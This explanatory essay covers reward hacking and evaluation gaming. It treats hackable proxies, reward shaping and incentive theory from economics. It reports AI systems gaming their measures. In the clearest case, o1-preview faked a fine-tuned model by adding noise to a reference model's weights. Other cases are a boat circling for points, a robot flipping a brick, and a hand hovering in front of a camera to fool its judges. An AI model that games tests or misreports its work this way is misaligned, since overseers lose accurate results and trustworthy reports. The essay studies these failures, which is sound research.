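# Narrow events or broad outcomes: how the choice of what to measure affects reward hacking and evaluation gaming

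## What it means for a reward to be narrow, broad or exploitable

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system scores highly on the measure its designers chose without doing what they wanted. That measure can range from a small event, such as a program passing a test, to a broad result, such as software that its users can rely on. A small event looks easier to exploit because there is only one thing to fake. A broad result looks safer, but judging it takes longer and costs more. How accurate these impressions are depends on what "narrow" and "broad" mean and what makes a measure exploitable.

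### Rewards, proxies and hacking

Most of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. An agent takes an action in one state and moves to another, and a reward function assigns a number to what it did. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same state, while a stochastic policy picks at random, with some probability for each action. Training tries to increase the policy's expected total reward, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less. For a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next piece of text, and the policy is the model itself.

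Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method for language models, scores several attempts by the model at the same task. It then makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely in future, and those that scored below it less likely. GRPO doesn't take into account how an attempt got its score, so it reinforces a high-scoring attempt that involved cheating as strongly as an honest one with the same score.

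Researchers call the number that training raises the proxy reward, and what the designers care about the true reward. The two are rarely the same. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that leave the true reward unchanged or lower. *Specification gaming*, a 2020 post for the AI company DeepMind by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, describes a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the arm was not touching the block. The arm learned to flip the red block over, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward without stacking anything. Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification rather than the learning algorithm, and say a better algorithm can make things worse because it may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss.

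A related failure, evaluation gaming, can appear when nobody is training the system. It means getting a high score on a test of ability or behaviour without having what the testers want to measure. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a forum post, distinguishes two things that are often both called reward hacking. One is exploiting a faulty training reward, as in the Lego case. The other, which the post labels "task gaming", is cheating on a task described to the model in words. In one of the post's examples, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's o1-preview to speed up a script that fine-tunes another model, without changing what the script does. After a few failed attempts, o1-preview rewrote the script to copy a reference model and add random noise to its weights, so that the result would look fine-tuned.

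The two failures often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A model can learn flattery from a faulty reward without cheating on any stated task, and it can learn to cheat on tasks even when the training reward labelled every outcome correctly. Experiments on training rewards therefore provide only indirect evidence about tests, and vice versa.

### Scope, timing and control

A criterion is whatever someone checks in order to give a reward or a score, and its scope is the number of relevant features it covers. In the Lego task, the criterion covered one feature, the height of a face. Krakovna and colleagues write that a fuller version would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. They call a specification that misses one of these conditions "too broad". More outcomes pass when a condition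 is missing, but the specification also checks fewer features. It is therefore narrow in scope, which is the sense that matters for comparing small events with broad results.

Process and outcome rewards differ only in timing, which is separate from how narrow or broad a reward is. If a model solves a mathematics problem in ten lines, a process reward scores every line, while an outcome reward scores the attempt once it is over. An outcome reward in mathematics is usually narrow, even though "outcome" suggests something large, because it compares one final number with an answer key. A process reward that marks each line right or wrong measures ten narrow events. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also calls rewards that check only final answers narrow. It warns that such rewards encourage a model to guess or to make up its reasoning, since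 a valid proof and a fabricated one can receive the same score.

Control is how easily the agent can produce the measured event without doing the intended task. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that was rewarded when people watching it on video judged that it had grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. A win at chess is a single event, about as narrow as a criterion can be, but in a properly run game the agent can only win by outplaying its opponent. If the agent could edit the record of the game, its control would rise sharply even though the criterion stayed the same.

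Scope and control tend to change together, because every feature added to a criterion is one more thing the agent has to get right or fake. The robot hand shows that they are still separate properties. A person judging a whole scene can take in many features, yet a hand in front of the lens was enough to fool the evaluator. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) makes a similar distinction between cases of reward hacking where the reward itself is flawed and cases where bugs or gaps in the environment let the agent bypass the challenge. Designers can fix the first kind by changing what they reward, while the second usually requires changes to the environment. The boundary is fuzzy, as the paper acknowledges, because the reward and the environment together define the task.

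### A robot that cleans three rooms

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of a hackable reward and introduced it with a household robot. The robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, including none, so it has eight possible plans. Each room has a value, and a plan's total is the sum of the values of the rooms it includes. The table gives the totals under five sets of values, written in the order attic, bedroom, kitchen.

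| Rooms cleaned | [1, 1, 1] | [1, 0, 0] | [1, 1, 0] | [1, 1.5, 2] | [1, 1.5, 3] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| All three | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

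Suppose first that the owner values all rooms equally, [1, 1, 1], but the robot's reward covers only the attic, [1, 0, 0]. Cleaning the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and has a true value of 1, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 and has a true value of 2. The proxy ranks the two plans in the wrong order, so a robot that switched from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning the attic would increase its proxy reward while reducing the true value to the owner.

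Adding the bedroom to the proxy gives [1, 1, 0]. This proxy still omits the kitchen, but it never ranks a plan above one with a higher true total. A plan with a higher proxy total must include at least one more of the two rewarded rooms than the other plan. The other plan can make up at most one room, the kitchen, so its true total can equal but not exceed the first plan's. For example, attic alone and kitchen alone have proxy totals of 1 and 0, but each has a true total of 1.

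A proxy can also cover every room but get their relative worth wrong. The proxy [1, 1, 1] counts rooms. If the true values are [1, 1.5, 2], counting is good enough because more rooms are always worth more. The best single room is worth 2 and the worst pair 2.5, while the best pair is worth 3.5 and all three rooms 4.5. If the kitchen's true value is 3 instead, counting can rank the options wrongly. The kitchen alone is then worth more than the attic and bedroom together, 3 to 2.5, but the proxy gives the kitchen 1 and the pair 2.

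As a rule of thumb, Skalse and colleagues suggest that a proxy can leave out details if all the omitted details together matter less than any one that remains. The proxy [1, 1, 0] is a borderline case, since the kitchen matters just as much as the attic. The appendix to *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* extends the example to any number of rooms and finds no simple rule for what can safely be omitted, so it seems one has to check that the proxy never reverses the true ranking of two sets of rooms.

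These cases show that a proxy's scope doesn't determine whether it is safe. The proxy [1, 1, 0] is safe even though it leaves out a room, while [1, 1, 1] covers every room and is hackable when the true values are [1, 1.5, 3]. With those same true values, the proxy [0, 0, 1], which rewards only the kitchen, never ranks a worse plan above a better one, because every plan that includes the kitchen is worth at least 3 and every plan without it is worth at most 2.5. However, once the robot has cleaned the kitchen, it has nothing more to gain and may stop there, with a true total of 3. The hackable proxy rewards it for going on to clean every room, which is worth 5.5.

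The general definition replaces plans with policies. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π under two reward functions. The pair of reward functions is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Otherwise the pair is unhackable. Ties alone do not make a pair hackable under this definition. Two reward functions are equivalent if they rank all the policies in the same order, and a reward function is trivial if it gives every policy the same value.

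Simplification is a special case of unhackability. One reward function simplifies another if it ties some policies that the other ranks differently, while keeping all of the other's ties and reversing none of its rankings. The room-counting proxy [1, 1, 1] is a simplification of [1, 1.5, 2] because the true values give all eight plans different totals and the proxy only adds ties. The proxy [1, 1, 0] and the true values [1, 1, 1] are also an unhackable pair, but this proxy is not a simplification because it breaks the tie between the attic and the kitchen.

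### Why almost every proxy is hackable

So far the robot has chosen one plan and carried it out. If it can choose at random between plans, the safe cases disappear. With true values [1, 1, 1] and proxy values [1, 1, 0], cleaning the kitchen for certain has a proxy value of 0 and a true value of 1. Tossing a coin and cleaning the attic only on heads has an expected value of 0.5 on both, so it has a higher proxy value than the kitchen but a lower true value. The room-counting proxy fails in the same way when the true values are [1, 1.5, 2]. Cleaning the attic and bedroom with probability 0.6, and doing nothing otherwise, has an expected proxy value of 1.2 and an expected true value of 1.5, while cleaning the kitchen has a proxy value of 1 and a true value of 2.

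Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. Over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable (free of reversals) only if one of them is constant or the two are equivalent, meaning that they rank every policy the same way. The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case, but the corollary in the main text allows for both.

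The proof rests on a fact about how rewards add up. For each state s and action a, let F(s, a) be the number of times a policy can expect to take that action in that state, with later visits discounted. These are the policy's visit counts. Its value is then

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a),

a weighted sum in which the reward function supplies the weights. For the robot, which makes a single choice, the visit counts are just the probabilities of the eight plans.

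One can picture each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. Because the value is a weighted sum of these counts, all the points with the same value under a given reward lie on a flat sheet, and the sheets for different values are parallel. The set of all stochastic policies fills a solid region of this space, so a slight change in the probabilities of a policy inside the region can move it in any direction. The proxy's sheet through that policy's point separates the directions that increase the proxy from those that decrease it, and the true reward's sheet through the same point does likewise for the true reward. If the two sheets cross at an angle, the proxy goes up and the true reward goes down in a wedge between them. The wedge contains policies because the region is solid, and any one of them, paired with the starting policy, makes the rewards hackable. The rewards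 can be unhackable only if the two sheets coincide. If both rewards then increase in the same direction, they rank all policies the same way, because the sheets are flat and parallel. If they increase in opposite directions, every improvement in one is a loss in the other.

This also explains why the robot's fixed plans could be safe. Eight separate points leave gaps, and a wedge can fall into one. Skalse and colleagues showed that for any finite set of policies, some unhackable proxy is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result slightly by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. With only two distinct policies, a second reward can only agree with the first, disagree with it or be constant. The paper also proves the main theorem differently, by comparing the directions in which the two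 values rise fastest.

Ruling out bad policies does not restore safety, because the theorem still holds for the set of policies within some small distance of the best achievable value. It also holds for the set of nearly deterministic policies. Each of these sets still contains a solid piece of the policy space. Language models choose their words at random, so the gaps between deterministic policies do not protect them. It is less clear whether the policies that one particular network can represent include a solid piece, and Skalse and colleagues only partly worked out what happens in infinite sets without one.

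### Proxies that leave features out

The theorem does not quantify the damage. An earlier paper, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), examines how severe the damage can be when the proxy omits features that matter, which is the purest case of narrow scope. In its model, the world has L attributes, and a person's utility rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so increasing one attribute eventually requires reducing another. The agent's proxy depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and the agent keeps raising the proxy as far as the resource limit allows.

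Their first result is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the agent could lower an omitted attribute a little more and use the freed resources to increase a measured one, which would raise the proxy further, so the state would not be final.

That need not be a disaster, but the paper's second result gives the conditions under which it is. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which is roughly what happens when every attribute has diminishing returns or rising costs. The agent then eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds whichever attributes the designer picks, as long as at least one is left out.

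Their worked example is a system that recommends content. The designer's utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four attributes can total at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. In their simulation, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. Every other choice of two attributes also ends in a loss of utility.

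The harm from a narrow criterion depends on how far the things it ignores can deteriorate, as well as on how many of them there are. If no attribute in this example can fall below zero, an agent that maximises all four gives each a value of 5, for a utility of 20. Maximising a proxy that covers three attributes gives a utility of about 17.3, compared with 14.1 for two and 10 for one. Utility therefore falls gradually as the proxy narrows, and none of these proxies is ruinous. Without that floor, as in the theorem, leaving out one attribute can reduce utility as much as leaving out three.

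Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two remedies. If the agent can keep the omitted attributes unchanged, any gain in a suitably built proxy is a real gain. Alternatively, the person can keep replacing the proxy, each time choosing the attributes that currently matter most. This works only if the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often the person updates the proxy. Using both remedies together leads to the best possible state. A criterion can therefore stay narrow at each step and still lead to a good broad result if somebody keeps revising it.

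### How often and how badly

Skalse and colleagues argue from their theorem that an agent cannot be rewarded for a narrow task without risking behaviour that goes against people's broader values, so a reward function has to encode those values or risk being hacked. The impossibility follows from the theorem if the narrow reward is treated as a proxy for the broad values. But the theorem applies equally to broad proxies. Profit or a rating of overall quality covers a great deal, but it would still be hackable unless it ranked every policy exactly as the true reward does. Almost no proxy meets that condition, so it is little help in choosing whether to reward a small event or a large result.

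The definition is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. One reversed pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if that pair would never come up in training. In their example, a proxy for clean dishes would undervalue a policy that solves climate change while the agent is learning to wash dishes, but this is not a practical concern. They suggest a looser version that would ignore differences in true reward below some threshold.

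Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, makes a related objection to explanations that start from lost information. Wang and colleagues trace reward hacking to the compression of many human concerns into a simple score, together with strong optimisation and the way models and their judges adapt to each other. Wahi accepts much of this but observes that compression alone does not prove that hacking must occur, since a single number can preserve all the ordering a task needs. For example, a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant still ranks every outcome correctly, even though all its values are wrong. Hacking depends on whether optimisation will lead the agent to the proxy's errors. The agent's control therefore matters too, because training is likely to reinforce errors that the agent can easily reach.

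Hackability also doesn't distinguish a disappointing result from a harmful one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes this objection and proposes comparing an agent's results with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. By that standard the cleaning robot never does harm, because at worst it cleans nothing and leaves the house as dirty as it would have been without a robot. The recommender system can leave the community worse off than the ranking it replaced, so it can do harm.

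Laidlaw and colleagues proposed another definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable only if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. The room-counting proxy with true values of [1, 1.5, 3], which is hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, cannot be hackable under this one. The policy that maximises the proxy cleans all three rooms, and no reference policy can earn more true reward than that.

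There is some evidence on how often optimising a proxy eventually lowers the true reward, though it comes from small artificial environments. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) generated grids, trees and random environments with up to a few hundred states. They drew pairs of reward functions at random and blended each pair to make proxies at various distances from the true reward, then optimised each proxy increasingly hard. In 19.3% of 30,400 data points, the true reward first rose and then fell. The theorem would class nearly all of these proxies as hackable, so most hackable proxies in this sample did not produce that pattern. The figure is little guide to the rate in real training, where people write the rewards and the environments are far larger. In a further experiment, the drop tended to be larger when the proxy was further from the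 true reward, with a modest correlation of 0.29. Distance here means the angle between the two reward functions after removing differences that cannot affect how they rank policies, and it is zero exactly when the rankings agree. By this measure, a proxy that covers one feature can be closer to the true reward than a proxy that covers many.

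## A boat race that paid for events along the way

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a computer game in which players race boats around a course. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players score points by hitting targets along the route, not by moving around the course. OpenAI assumed that this score would reflect how well a boat raced.

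OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its laps to hit them just as they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than was possible by completing the course in the normal way.

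The score was also a test result, because OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark for learning algorithms on racing games. On that benchmark, an algorithm that produced a circling boat would outscore a human who raced. Krakovna and colleagues argue that this is a problem for a researcher who wants a boat that races, but not for one testing how well an algorithm maximises a given score, who can count the circling as a success.

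### Why designers reward steps along the way

If the boat were rewarded only for finishing, it might never learn to finish. An untrained agent acts more or less at random, and if random actions never reach the finish, every attempt earns zero and training has nothing to reinforce. Reward shaping addresses this by adding rewards for steps along the way. In *Shaping*, a set of lecture slides, Parr (2024) compares this to teaching a dog to fetch slippers. The trainer first rewards the dog for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, and only later for bringing them.

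The Lego-stacking robot from the previous section shows how much difference shaping can make. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) gave a simulated arm 7.5 seconds to pick up one brick and stack it on another. With a reward only for a finished stack, the arm never learned the task. With an extra reward for lifting the brick, it learned to grasp, but slowly. Adding a reward for reaching the brick made it learn to grasp faster, but it still didn't stack. It learned the whole task only when the reward also rose smoothly as the gripper approached the first brick and as the first brick approached the second.

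*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) quotes Sutton and Barto's long-standing textbook advice not to use the reward to tell an agent how to do a task, because an agent rewarded for subgoals may find a way to achieve them without achieving the real goal.

### When circling beats finishing

An example with invented numbers shows when this happens. Suppose a boat is at a junction. The finish line is five steps straight ahead, and reaching it earns 100 points. To the side is a lagoon, where a lap takes five steps and ends back at the junction. On the last step of each lap, the boat hits a target worth 10 points, which reappears in time for the next lap. The discount factor γ reduces later rewards. The first step's reward counts in full, the second's is multiplied by γ, the third's by γ², and so on.

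By the fifth step, the boat has either finished and earned 100 points or done a lap and earned 10. In the second case it can still finish, but five steps later, when the bonus is worth only 100γ⁵. Doing a lap first is therefore better if

10 + 100γ⁵ > 100.

With γ = 0.95, the left side is 87.4, so the boat should finish at once. With γ = 0.99, it is 105.1, so the boat should do a lap. Each lap brings it back to the same choice at the junction, so the best plan is to circle forever. The two options are equally good when γ⁵ = 0.9, or γ ≈ 0.979.

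A larger finishing bonus would also solve the problem, but the designer has to know how large. With γ = 0.99, the bonus must exceed 10/(1 − γ⁵), or about 204 points. If the lagoon had three such targets, the bonus would have to exceed 612. Without discounting, no bonus would be large enough, because the boat could keep collecting targets indefinitely. In this example, an agent that gives more weight to the future is more likely to circle.

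### Progress without a penalty for retreat

A reward for getting closer to a goal can create the same kind of loop as a video game's reappearing targets. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent earned a reward whenever it rode closer to the goal and lost nothing when it rode further off. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It earned rewards on the part of each circle where it approached the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

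Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a row of positions with a goal at one end. Each step loses the agent 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. If each step forward earns a bonus of 3, a step forward and a step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, so an agent that shuttles back and forth for long enough will earn more than the goal's 100 points. If each step back loses an extra 3 points, the pair totals 2 − 4 = −2, the same as with no bonus or penalty.

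### Shaping that cannot pay for a loop

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually higher for states closer to the goal. A move from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and pays when it moves back. To see what this does over a whole attempt, take three moves, from s₀ to s₃, and discount each reward as before:

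[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and only the first and last potentials remain. After T moves, the total is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). Designers set the potential to zero in any state that ends the attempt, which leaves −Φ(s₀). If the attempt never ends, γᵀ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches the same number, provided the potentials are bounded. Shaping therefore adds the same total to every policy that starts from s₀, so whichever policy was best without it is still best.

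In the boat example, suppose the designer drops the target and sets the potential to −10 for each step that remains to the finish. The junction, five steps from the finish, then has a potential of −50, and the next position towards the finish has a potential of −40. With γ = 0.99, the first step towards the finish earns 0.99 × (−40) + 50 = 10.4 points. A first step into the lagoon, to a position six steps from the finish, earns 0.99 × (−60) + 50 = −9.4 points. The boat gets a useful signal long before it has ever finished a race.

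With γ = 0.99, a full lap earns (γ⁵ − 1) × (−50), or about 2.45 points. The lap also delays the run to the finish by five steps. The shaping rewards on that run are worth 50 points from the junction, and the delay reduces their value by 2.45 points, which cancels the gain. The table gives the discounted totals for three plans, using the same γ.

| Plan | Finishing bonus only | Bonus and target | Bonus and potential-based shaping |
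|---|---|---|---|
| Finish at once | 96.1 | 96.1 | 146.1 |
| One lap, then finish | 91.4 | 101.0 | 141.4 |
| Circle for ever | 0 | 196.0 | 50.0 |

Each value in the last column is 50 more than the one in the first, so the shaped reward and the bonus alone rank all policies in the same order. That makes them equivalent under Skalse and colleagues' theorem. The theorem therefore allows rewards along the way, but only if they don't change the ranking.

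Ng and colleagues also showed that the rule is necessary in general, because any other form of shaping can make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. Other forms don't do this in every environment, though, and designers do use them. *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) gave an agent early rewards within 200 metres of its destination, but only once at each location and only while the distance was falling, so that it couldn't keep collecting rewards around the goal. A longer path could still earn slightly more than a shorter one, as the paper acknowledges, and its reported results count only the rewards for arriving. Other designers phase out the early rewards as training goes on.

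### What the guarantee leaves out

Potential-based shaping doesn't change which behavior is best under the final reward the designer has stated, even if that reward is wrong. If the target in the example still gave 10 points, adding the same potential would raise every total in the middle column by 50, and circling would still be best. In CoastRunners, the targets were the game's own scoring system, and OpenAI had taken the score as the measure of success. Better shaping alone would not have fixed this, although Krakovna and colleagues' description of the targets as a badly designed shaping reward suggests it would. Somebody would first have had to replace the score with a reward for finishing the race.

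The guarantee is also about which policy is best, and training may not find that policy. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested this on two small grid worlds, one with a wall to get past and one with a line of lava that ends the attempt. The agent could see only the squares near it. In one condition, they rewarded every reduction in the straight-line distance to the goal and ignored every increase, much as in the bicycle experiment. The agent did not learn either task in any of the 20 runs. It could get about 2 points by moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares, while a direct route to the goal gave less than 2, including all bonuses.

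They then used the same distance as a potential. On the wall task, this agent reached the goal in 97% of its final attempts, compared with 100% for an agent without shaping. On the lava task, it reached the goal in 61%, compared with 76% without shaping. The straight line often led into the lava rather than to the gap, and a potential based on the shortest safe path raised success to 93%. Both potentials leave the best policy essentially unchanged, so they differ in how well they guide an agent that hasn't found it yet.

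Straight-line shaping also raised the share of early training attempts that ended in lava from 23% to 53%. This happened because a rule sets the potential to zero when an attempt ends. Halfway to the goal, the agent's potential is −0.5, so stepping into lava immediately earns 0.5 points, while the best step forward earns about 0.12. Dying gains the agent nothing over the whole attempt, since the shaping total is the same for every ending, but an agent early in training has not yet learned this.

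With a smaller field of view, the agent failed in a different way. On the wall task, 3 of the 10 runs with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned the task, while all 10 runs without shaping learned it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was the small positive reward this potential gives at every step, even when the agent stands still. They made those rewards negative by adding a constant to the potential, but 2 of 10 new runs still failed, and the cause is unknown. The results show that a reward can be safe in theory and still hinder learning, though the failure rates may not carry over beyond these small tasks and the one learning algorithm tested.

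Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical guarantee also assumes a fixed potential, but in many current systems the guidance changes during training as value estimates improve and feedback shifts.

### The Lego brick and the camera

Rewarding physical results and leaving the route to the agent can also fail, though the boat and the bicycle might suggest it is the safest course. The Lego robot's designers rewarded it when the brick was at least 3 centimetres above the table, which they thought was possible only if the arm was holding it. The reward depended on the brick's height, so the arm could not earn it merely by repeating a movement. But in one version the designers measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm earned the reward by flipping the brick over.

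Krakovna and colleagues present the flip as a failure to specify the final outcome. Popov and colleagues list it as a failure of their intermediate reward for grasping. The flip did involve a reward along the way, but the fault was that the criterion covered too little, not when it was applied. If the designers had checked the height of that one point only at the end, a flipped brick would have passed just as easily.

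In another version, the same robot failed in a way that resembles the boat. It picked up the brick but did not stack it. The arm received the grasping reward for as long as it held the brick, and stacking would have meant losing that reward before the stacking reward began. The brick was actually in the gripper, so a more thorough check of the grasp would not have helped.

Popov and colleagues also trained agents without rewards along the way. They started some attempts partway through the task, in positions taken from the successful attempts of an agent they had already trained. In some of these positions, the arm was close enough to stack the bricks by chance, so the reward for a finished stack was sufficient. Every agent they trained this way learned the full task within a million steps. The drawback is that this method needs a person or agent that can already do at least part of the task.

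Another option for tasks that are hard to specify is to have a person judge the result. OpenAI suggested this for CoastRunners, along with copying human players and learning from many similar games that the goal of a race is to finish. It thought a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling, which seems plausible because anyone watching could see that the boat was on fire and going round a lagoon.

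Asking people a broad question worked less well for the robot hand that hovered between the camera and the object, because the judges saw it through only one camera. What a judgement covers depends on the evidence the judges see as well as the question they are asked. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more feedback to correct such mistakes, but that would help only if it came from someone who could see the gap between the hand and the object. A second camera to the side would probably have helped more.

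### Which failures came from timing

The bicycle is the clearest example of a failure caused by when the reward was measured. If Randløv and Alstrøm had measured the distance to the goal only once, at the end of the ride, a full circle would have earned nothing, even though distance is a very narrow criterion. Potential-based shaping has much the same effect while still giving the agent guidance at every step. The arm that kept holding its brick is another timing failure, because it lost reward by moving on to the next stage.

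In the cases of the flipped brick and the hovering hand, the checks measured too little. Checking later or less often would not have helped, because both would have passed at any time.

CoastRunners had both faults. The first was a matter of timing, since the boat could earn the same points again and again. Awarding the accumulated score at the end of the race would not have helped, because the repeated laps would still have counted. Checking at the end which targets the boat had hit, and counting each only once, would have removed the reason to circle. But the boat could then have hit every target and stopped short of the finish line, because the score did not measure the race itself. Designers can correct the first fault with a formula that works for any final reward. To correct the second, they have to notice what the reward leaves out, including when the steps they reward are lines of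 mathematical reasoning.

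## A teacher paid by test scores

Employers also have to choose between rewarding what they can measure and what they want, and much of the theory about this comes from economics. Economists call the employer the principal and the worker the agent. In their standard example, a school system wants teachers to teach creative thinking as well as basic skills, but its standardised tests cover only basic skills. It has to decide how much of teachers' pay should depend on pupils' scores.

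### Tasks that compete for attention

Supporters of test-based pay argued that it would make teachers work harder. Opponents replied that teachers would neglect whatever the tests left out, and that a fixed wage would be better. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) showed that the opponents can be right even if the tests are perfectly accurate and teachers respond strongly to pay.

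A simplified version of their model shows why. Suppose a teacher puts effort a₁ into basic skills and a₂ into thinking skills, and each unit of either is worth 1 to the school. The effort costs the teacher

½a₁² + ½a₂² + c·a₁a₂,

minus some satisfaction from each unit of work, which is enough for the teacher to do some of both without a bonus. The number c describes how much the tasks compete. If c is positive, working more on one task makes the other more tiring. If c is negative, the tasks support each other.

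Now suppose the school pays a bonus b for each unit of effort on basic skills, which the test measures exactly. Each unit of effort the teacher adds to basic skills reduces effort on thinking skills by c units, so the school gains 1 − c. The added unit costs the teacher b, so the school should raise the bonus until b = 1 − c. If the tasks are independent (c = 0), the best bonus is 1, the full value of the work. If c = 0.5, the best bonus is 0.5. If c = 1, the teacher's cost depends only on total effort, and the best bonus is zero. If c is negative, the bonus should exceed 1, because paying for basic skills also increases effort on thinking skills.

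Holmstrom and Milgrom apply the extreme case to home renovation. A customer can easily check whether a contractor finished on time, but not whether the contractor was courteous or paid attention to detail. If the job is worthless without those qualities, and the contractor's cost depends only on total effort, the best contract pays a fixed price, because any bonus for speed would draw all the effort into speed. Under a fixed price, the contractor still works up to the point where more work would be unpleasant, and has no reason not to divide that effort as the customer wishes. This result assumes the contractor will do some work without a bonus. Otherwise, a fixed price would buy nothing.

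The principal can also divide the work differently. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving one worker the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and giving another worker the rest. A school could do this if one teacher could teach basic skills and another could teach thinking skills at a different time of day.

### Altered answers in Chicago

Teachers can also raise scores without teaching anything. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for signs of this in Chicago's public schools. They had pupils' answers to every question on a multiple-choice test taken in grades three to seven between 1993 and 2000, and they combined two kinds of evidence. One was a large rise in a class's scores followed by a small rise or a fall the next year, as you would expect if the pupils had not learned the material. The other was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as many pupils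 giving the same block of answers, or a class missing easy questions but getting hard ones right.

Suspicious answers and large swings in scores can each arise by chance, and across most classrooms the two were only slightly related. Among the classrooms with the most suspicious answers, however, large swings were far more common. Jacob and Levitt used the slight relationship in the middle of the range to predict how many of these classrooms would have large swings without cheating, and counted the excess as cheating. Depending on the thresholds they used, they estimated that cheating occurred on at least one of four tests in 3.4% to 5.6% of classrooms each year.

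That is probably an underestimate, because the method caught fewer than 60% of cases when they simulated a teacher who corrected six answers for half the class. It wrongly flagged only 2% of simulated good teachers whose classes had improved by the same amount. The method could not show whether staff had altered the answer sheets, told pupils the answers during the test or shown them the material beforehand.

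In 2002 the school district let Jacob and Levitt retest more than 100 classrooms under controlled conditions, a few weeks after the original test. The table shows the average gains since the previous year for two of the groups, in the test's standard units. Across the district, gains on the original test averaged 14.3 in reading and 16.9 in mathematics.

| Classrooms | Reading, original test | Reading, retest | Maths, original test | Maths, retest |
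|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely to have cheated | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Large gains without suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |

The suspected classrooms lost most or all of their unusual gains, while the others kept nearly all of theirs. The test was equally narrow both times, so those losses came from taking away the staff's control over the answers. Adding subjects to the test would give teachers less reason to neglect them, but anyone who could alter the answer sheets could alter the new answers too.

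Cheating also responded to incentives. From 1996 the district put schools on probation if too few pupils reached national norms in reading, and it later required minimum scores before pupils in some grades could move up. For a class whose earlier results were one standard deviation below average, the probation policy raised the estimated chance of cheating on a given test by about 0.4 percentage points and the minimum-score policy raised it by about 0.65, from a baseline of 1.1%. Classes with above-average results showed no significant change. Cheating also depended on opportunity. It was about 50% more likely where teachers gave the test to their own pupils, and 65% less likely in mixed-grade classes, where a teacher would have needed two sets of answers.

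### Distortion and noise

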